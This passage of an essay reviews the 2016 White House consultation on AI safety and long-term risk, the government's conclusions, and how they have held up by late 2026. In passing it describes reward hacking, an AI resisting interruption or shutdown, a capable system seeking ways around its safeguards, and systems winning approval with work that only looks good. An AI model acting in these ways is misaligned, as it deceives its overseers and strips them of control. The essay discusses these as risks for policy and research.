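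The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied for the Future of Humanity Institute, his research group at the University of Oxford. He proposed four research topics that he called "shovel ready", meaning that researchers could start at once if they had the money. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper that uses a cleaning robot as its example, also lists two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking. Scalable oversight deals with cases where feedback is rare or stops. Bostrom's example of reward hacking was a system that causes problems to earn the reward for solving them. The third topic, interruptibility, would remove a system's incentive to resist people who interfere with it, so that they could halt even a very capable system in an emergency. The fourth, value learning, would allow a system to infer what people want without asking them, even though people don't always act rationally.

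All four can be studied on simple programs, which is how Dario Amodei had wanted to proceed in Pittsburgh. Andrew Critch, a research fellow at MIRI who sent his own response, thought such work was helpful but not enough, because some dangers would not show up in near-term systems. For example, two AI systems might coordinate with or threaten each other without exchanging a message, by simulating each other or proving theorems about what the other would do. Critch wrote that this could lead to behaviour that even expert computer scientists would find very counterintuitive.

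He also thought machine-learning researchers had the wrong habits for this work. They had advanced quickly by building things and seeing what happened, which was often faster than predicting the results. Computer-security engineers spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems because they expect an intelligent enemy to try. Critch called this a "security mindset" and wanted future AI developers to learn it. He argued that nobody should use trial and error on the first superintelligent machine, so researchers needed a theory that could predict its behaviour before anyone switched it on, even for a test.

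Amodei thought it was too early to work on superintelligence directly, whereas Critch wanted theory to come first. Their disagreement depends on whether theory can be useful without experiments to correct it. Soares gave two examples to show that it can. Mathematicians developed probability theory long before modern machine learning, and researchers now use it to prove that a program will very probably perform close to the best possible. The theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which gives similar guarantees for programs that classify things, is also older than the systems of 2016. Both theories were successful, but Soares chose them with hindsight and did not count the theories that turned out to be useless.

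### Who should pay for it?

OpenAI, then a young non-profit laboratory, wanted public money for research on value alignment. In a response submitted by the researcher Ian Goodfellow, it argued that funding could help researchers address the problem early "rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur". It considered this a very long-term need. Most of its safety section dealt with existing weaknesses. For example, tiny changes to a photograph of a stop sign, invisible to people, can make a program identify it as a yield sign.

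Aguirre explained that profitable AI systems attract investment, which produces more profitable systems. This cycle can leave out research on safety and ethics that the public needs but companies have little reason to fund. Mallah proposed that at least 5 percent of all AI funding go to making systems robust, understandable, safe and aligned with human values, but he didn't explain why he chose that figure.

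Support for looking further ahead also came from outside the AI safety organisations. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that General AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Like speakers in Pittsburgh, he accepted that testing can't prove a learning system safe. He therefore wanted each system to have a simple, fixed core that engineers could test thoroughly and nothing could override. Boeing was already looking into a separate device that would monitor an aircraft's automatic controls and take over if they went wrong. Beltran recalled that an unmanned Fire Scout helicopter had strayed over Washington in 2010 after its safeguards failed.

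### The case against worrying

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the largest society of AI researchers and a co-host of the Washington workshop, told OSTP that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. It said that successes on tightly structured problems, such as AlphaGo's, had misled people into thinking that machines now had general, human-like intelligence. The AAAI blamed Bostrom's book and prominent people from outside the field for spreading the idea, and warned against holding back research because of "false perceptions of threat".

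The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, gave a similar answer. Sven Koenig, who replied for the group, wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. He thought exaggerated hopes were as harmful as exaggerated fears, because people who overrate AI use it carelessly where it doesn't work, and their disappointment when it fails turns them against AI research in general.

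The AAAI cited no survey for its statement about most researchers, but Bostrom cited one that he had conducted with a colleague, Vincent Müller. Most of the experts who answered thought that before 2050 AI would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The AAAI's statement could still be true, since someone might expect machines to match people but doubt that they would go far beyond them. Bostrom also listed AI researchers who shared his concerns, including Russell, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, though DeepMind's own submission did not mention superintelligence. His list answers the charge that the worry came from outsiders, but it doesn't show how common the worry was.

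The two sides had fairly similar views on when AI might become dangerous. Bostrom accepted that it might not threaten society on a large scale for decades. The two sides disagreed about whether such a distant danger needed attention yet. Critch argued that a new field of research takes a long time to build, so people must begin well before they need the results. The AAAI and the ACM group were more concerned about the harm that public fear could do in the meantime.

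Tim Day, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, tried to dismiss the fear altogether. He argued that worries about rogue AI assume that machines can become sentient, with a will of their own, whereas AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". This is a fair reply to some of the letters in OSTP's file, such as one from a citizen, Christopher Brouns, who wrote that once robots became self-aware they would work only for their own survival. But it doesn't answer Russell, who had expressly set consciousness aside. The program that drains the river does so within its parameters, because people chose them badly.

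Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo made a more careful version of the argument. They thought the word "autonomous" misled the public. Nobody can foresee every move of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, they argued, but it certainly won't fly or climb the walls, because it has neither the instructions nor the parts. They also complained that people who imagine future AI forget the many human decisions it would take to get there, about what to fund, what to build and where to use it. This last point is a good one, because those decisions give governments and companies many chances to change course. The Roomba example is less reassuring, because a Roomba's body limits it so tightly. A program that can write software and send messages could do far more while staying within its limits.

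Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said the government shouldn't speak as if the danger of a runaway AI were known, because nobody had shown that one was possible, let alone measured the risk. He argued that alarming talk would invite reckless rules, which would delay real benefits such as better medical diagnosis. He wanted regulators to hold off until they could show that the harm they would prevent outweighed the benefits that would be lost.

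This is a sensible rule for most products, because officials can watch for early harm and then act. It suits long-term risk less well, because the people who feared such risk thought the first serious failure might be too large to correct. Hagemann also trusted private developers to deal with such problems and gave OpenAI as his example, though OpenAI was asking for public funding in the same file.

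### Where did they agree?

The AAAI was sceptical about superintelligence but still called safety research urgent. It wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. It wrote that systems making important decisions must act on values aligned with those of their users and society, but that nobody yet knew how to build such values into a machine. Koenig's list of open research problems included guaranteeing that AI systems are safe and getting them to reflect human values. Day asked the government to support basic research on safety and bias. Even Hagemann quoted with approval a Future of Life Institute statement supporting safety research. Google, X, MIRI, Oxford and the Future of Life Institute pointed to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as a good place to start.

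The AAAI and MIRI had different research in mind, however. The AAAI held that losing control of an AI system is "no different from" losing control of any other automatic system, so its new discipline could learn much from existing safety engineering. MIRI wanted that kind of work too, but also basic mathematics, such as a theory of how a reasoner should handle uncertainty about a calculation too long to carry out. The AAAI's comparison was reasonable for the systems of 2016, but it would fail for a system that, unlike a faulty autopilot, looked for ways around its safeguards.

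Those most worried about long-term risk asked for very little regulation. Soares advised "against broad regulatory interventions" because experts were so uncertain and AI could do so much good in the near future. Bostrom called regulation based on long-term risk "extremely premature and undesirable", since existing systems were far too weak to be a threat on that scale. Critch didn't think public fear was warranted yet, and warned that alarm would backfire. He wrote that experts who face sudden public criticism tend to become defensive and may declare a problem unimportant before thinking about it.

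The AAAI wanted more law than MIRI did. It proposed that lawyers, researchers and manufacturers draft model laws on who is to blame for an AI system's decisions, and that legislatures proceed one field at a time. It also asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could keep control. Its example was high-speed trading, where firms were already competing to decide fastest.

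A few respondents wanted strict rules. Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan imagined a social media company in 2032 whose AI system, told only to maximise profit, works out which party's president would be better for business and adjusts what voters in swing states see. He proposed requiring a licence, trained operators and government oversight for the riskiest systems, with stiff penalties for unauthorised use. He expected industry to fight this "tooth and nail".

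Respondents who agreed on research and regulation disagreed about competition. Soares, Critch and Mallah all feared a race to build very advanced AI, because developers who think they are about to lose will cut corners on safety. Soares and Mallah recommended incentives for companies and countries to work together. Critch thought the damage from a misaligned superintelligence would far exceed what any institution could lose by coming second, though he was unsure how to bring about cooperation. OpenAI, by contrast, argued that the United States had to stay ahead. It warned that countries that overtook the United States in AI would be able to "out-smart us", and pointed to China's plans for robotics. On those grounds it argued for easier immigration for researchers, which need not make anyone less careful.

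## What did the government conclude about long-term risk, and has it held up?

The October report deals with long-term risk in about a page. The NSTC wrote that General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". It then described the scenario that worried people, in which a sufficiently intelligent system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until machines are beyond human understanding or control and, at worst, humanity dies out. The NSTC concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

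The council held that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not fears about long-term risk were justified, so it did not need to settle that question. It still acknowledged that prudence required some attention to harmful superintelligence.

The argument has three premises:

- General AI is decades away, so nothing is urgent.
- Work on present security, privacy and safety problems builds the ability to handle later and larger ones.
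- No useful step exists that only the fears would justify.

If the claim about useful steps is true, the conclusion more or less follows from it alone. The other two claims are mainly reasons for believing that one.

### Was General AI decades away?

The NSTC saw a "broad chasm" between Narrow AI and General AI. Researchers had tried for decades to reach General AI by extending narrow systems but had made little progress, because each new problem seemed to need its own methods. The council also recalled that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

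But the report's own forecasts are hard to reconcile. In its cover letter, OSTP's director, John Holdren, and the US chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years, or by October 2036. Later in the report, the council cited the survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which half the respondents thought human-level General AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Accepting both figures would mean believing that the probability rises from very low to 50 percent in about four years.

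This is not quite a contradiction, since the council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain and never adopted them. It said it was following a consensus of private-sector experts, who may not have been the people surveyed. But "consensus" was too strong a word, because a footnote gives the range of expert opinion as "from 2030 to centuries from now", and 2030 was then only 14 years away.

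The council had good reason to distrust long-range forecasts about AI, including its own. It cited one review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. Another review covered 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which expected General AI within the next 20 years. This record is just as much a reason to doubt confident forecasts that General AI will *not* arrive in 20 years, though people usually take it as a warning against excitement. If experts forecast badly, it follows that the date is very uncertain, not that it is far away.

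### Does work on present risks carry over?

Some of what the government concluded has held up. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which they preferred. A program learned to predict the answers, and the robots learned to do what it predicted people would like. This was work on scalable oversight, one of the five problems that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated with a cleaning robot. OpenAI later used the same method to train ChatGPT, so research on toy systems produced something useful for far stronger ones.

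But the method only works if people can tell good work from bad. A system much more capable than its judges might win their approval with work that only looks good, and no amount of practice on weak systems removes that difficulty. The NSTC's list of present risks was also broad. Computer security is relevant to containing a powerful system, but rules on the privacy of medical records are of very little help with a machine that resists being switched off.

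The council also wanted investment in research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed", rather than relying on carry-over alone. This recommendation is sensible, but it weakens the claim that policy would be the same either way, because a government that was certain superintelligence could never be dangerous would have less reason to pay for such research.

### Was there nothing extra to do?

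MIRI's submission contained a possible counterexample. In it, Nate Soares recommended incentives for companies and countries to cooperate instead of racing to build very advanced AI. The case for such incentives depends heavily on whether fears about superintelligence are sound. If superintelligence poses no special danger, a race to build it is ordinary competition, which governments normally encourage, but if it is dangerous, the race is one of the main ways things could go wrong.

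However, Soares proposed them for the long term, and the NSTC was addressing the near to medium term, so strictly speaking both could be right. The counterexample works only if cooperation takes so long to arrange that somebody has to start early. That seems likely for agreements between rival countries and less so for those between a few companies.

Suppose a step brings a net benefit *b* if the fears are justified and a net loss *c* if they aren't, and let *p* be the probability that they are. The step is worth taking when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). If the benefit is a thousand times the loss, the step is worth taking at any probability above about 0.1 percent. A low probability of disaster was therefore not enough to justify leaving superintelligence out of policy. The council's conclusion also depended on there being no worthwhile step of this kind available.

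The formula is easy to abuse, because a large enough *b* can justify almost anything. Nobody knew whether *b* was even positive for most steps people might have proposed in 2016. Early regulation is the clearest case. Soares and Bostrom both advised against it, though they took the danger more seriously than almost anyone. The council's premise was about right for regulation, but weaker for research, where a late start can't be made up, and for competition between developers.

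### How would anyone know that General AI was coming?

President Obama made a similar argument in an interview with *Wired* that October, which MIRI quoted. He said general AI was still "a reasonably long way away", and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. But he thought it somewhat prudent to think about "benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was approaching. With three or five decades' warning, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

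This plan depends on early signs that people can recognise. At the workshops and related meetings, officials had asked researchers what those signs would be, and the NSTC sorted the answers into three kinds.

Some researchers expected narrow systems to broaden gradually until one could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks. The council's example of a milestone was a robot as good as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning. Others looked for AI's methods to be unified. In 2016 different uses relied on different methods, and a milestone would be a single method that could replace several. A third group expected progress from solving specific technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. A program trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn Chinese-to-French translation, or poetry in Russian,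 much more quickly.

Four of the report's 23 recommendations bear on watching for General AI and preparing for it, and a fifth bears on safety:

| Recommendation | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The NSTC's subcommittee on AI | Monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials on milestones, and consider reporting to the public |
| 11 | The government | Monitor AI in other countries |
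| 12 | Industry | Keep the government informed, including about milestones likely to be reached soon |
| 13 | The government | Give priority to basic and long-term AI research |
| 19 | AI and safety professionals | Work together towards a mature field of AI safety engineering |

In Recommendation 13, "long-term" refers to research that takes many years to produce results, which private firms tend to neglect, rather than to research on long-term risk. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the recommendation set aside no share of any increase for safety. More money for basic research could just as easily bring General AI closer. Recommendation 19 was addressed to professional societies and came with no funding.

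More importantly, the council didn't say what the government should do once somebody reached a milestone. It did foresee that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and so harder to monitor. That happened. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it withheld the model's size and the details of its training.

MIRI was still pleased. It called the report "very promising", pointed to its support for research on longer-term capabilities, and reprinted the passage about "little impact on current policy" without objecting. MIRI had asked for research, not rules, and on paper it got most of what it wanted.

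The NSTC also reported a "general consensus" among those who answered the request for information that broad regulation would be inadvisable at that time. That is a fair summary of the responses, since both those worried about long-term risk and those sceptical of it said so. The council went further and wrote that commenters found the goals and structure of existing regulation sufficient. That leaves out the respondents who wanted licences for the riskiest systems and the researchers' society that wanted model laws on liability.

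### What became of the recommendations?

The NSTC published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* alongside the October report. One of its seven strategies was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems, and that section treated long-term risk more seriously than the report had. It considered systems that might one day rewrite their own software, and called for research on designs that check whether a system still follows its makers' goals, ways to confine a system during evaluation, methods for learning people's values, and values that would survive a system's changes to itself. These topics closely matched the concerns of MIRI and Bostrom. But the plan left each agency to decide what to fund.

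Three months later Donald Trump became president. OSTP had no confirmed director for almost two years. In May 2018 the White House set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence under the NSTC, and that September the committee asked for comments on updating the research plan. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, lists 46 responses, compared with 161 in 2016. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, OpenAI and the Niskanen Center all wrote again. Bostrom's institute, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute are not on the list. The 2018 request covered only the research plan, which may explain part of the drop.

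The updated plan, released in June 2019, kept the seven strategies, including the one on safety, and added an eighth on partnerships with industry. So the research side of the 2016 work survived a change of president and party, at least as a statement of priorities.

The monitoring is harder to trace. NITRD's notice shows that the NSTC's subcommittee on machine learning and AI, which was supposed to track the milestones, still existed in the autumn of 2018. Recommendation 10 required reports only to senior officials, so the lack of public reports doesn't prove that the subcommittee stopped monitoring. In October 2023, President Biden went beyond Recommendation 12 and ordered developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

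### The forecast and the milestones in late 2026

In November 2016, within six weeks of the October report, Google described a translation system that reached part of the transfer-learning milestone. After learning Japanese–English and Korean–English, it could translate between Japanese and Korean, a pair it had not been trained on. The language models of 2026 go far beyond the council's example. A single model translates between dozens of languages, writes Russian verse and computer programs, and answers questions about photographs. There has been much progress on unification too, as developers now use closely related methods to build systems for text, images and speech.

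The housecleaning robot has been slower to arrive. When the company 1X began taking orders for a home robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators steer the machine remotely through chores it hadn't learned. The robot was an odd milestone, though, because the council defined General AI by cognitive tasks and much of housework is manual. A machine could meet that definition without being able to clean a house.

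By the researchers' own tests, the warning signs have appeared, and in years instead of decades. These signs don't show how much further there is to go, and people in the industry seem to disagree about that. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) gives only an impression that Chinese AI companies seem to be coming round to the idea of General AI but not to superintelligence.

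The cover letter's forecast runs to 2036, ten years from now, and may still prove correct. It will be wrong if Wang is right that superintelligence is coming soon and "soon" means by 2036, because superintelligence would far exceed the broad human-level ability that the letter described as very unlikely by then. But "soon" is vague, and Wang, an executive at a company that develops AI, is not a neutral forecaster.

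The premise that no extra action was needed has held up worst. In 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Jack Clark's newsletter described a statement in which some 1,337 employees, including senior people from all the major Western laboratories, asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. A pause gives up real benefits, so it makes sense only if the danger is real. What a government should do therefore now depends heavily on whether the fears are justified.

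The council may still have been right about 2016. Its claim covered only the near and medium term, and for regulation it was probably true then. But a claim like that eventually goes out of date, and somebody has to notice when it does, so the questions left open in the monitoring recommendations mattered more than they seemed to at the time.

### How does the US government treat superintelligence now?

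The official meaning of "superintelligence" has changed since 2016. In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Giella, the order uses the existing legal definition of AI for the new term: a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards objectives people set. That definition would cover Surtrac, the traffic-light program from the Washington workshop. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said Congress would reserve the term for models that have reached or are close to the "high bar" of superintelligence.

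Policy has changed more than the vocabulary has. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing.

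This resembles Recommendations 10 and 12, in that the government measures progress and industry keeps it informed. It is more concrete than anything in the October report but narrower, because it measures hacking skill rather than the breadth of ability that would mark General AI. The public may learn little from the process because it is classified. The Commerce Department also runs voluntary reviews, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) found that these had already covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

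The government now treats control of AI systems as a present problem. A White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, first met formally on 15 October. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force also told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their systems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The equivalent request in 2016 was for news of milestones.

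The government is still reluctant to regulate AI, but for a different reason. In 2016 it considered the danger too distant to justify new rules. Now Scott Kupor, the task force's co-chair, argues that the technology moves too fast, and he told Curi that the worst thing would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and regulate on that basis. Others in Washington draw the opposite conclusion from that speed. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Trump himself said that week that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", according to Giella.

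The American and Chinese presidents have also taken up cooperation between rivals, which Soares had recommended for the long term. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. jacquesthibs noted that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.
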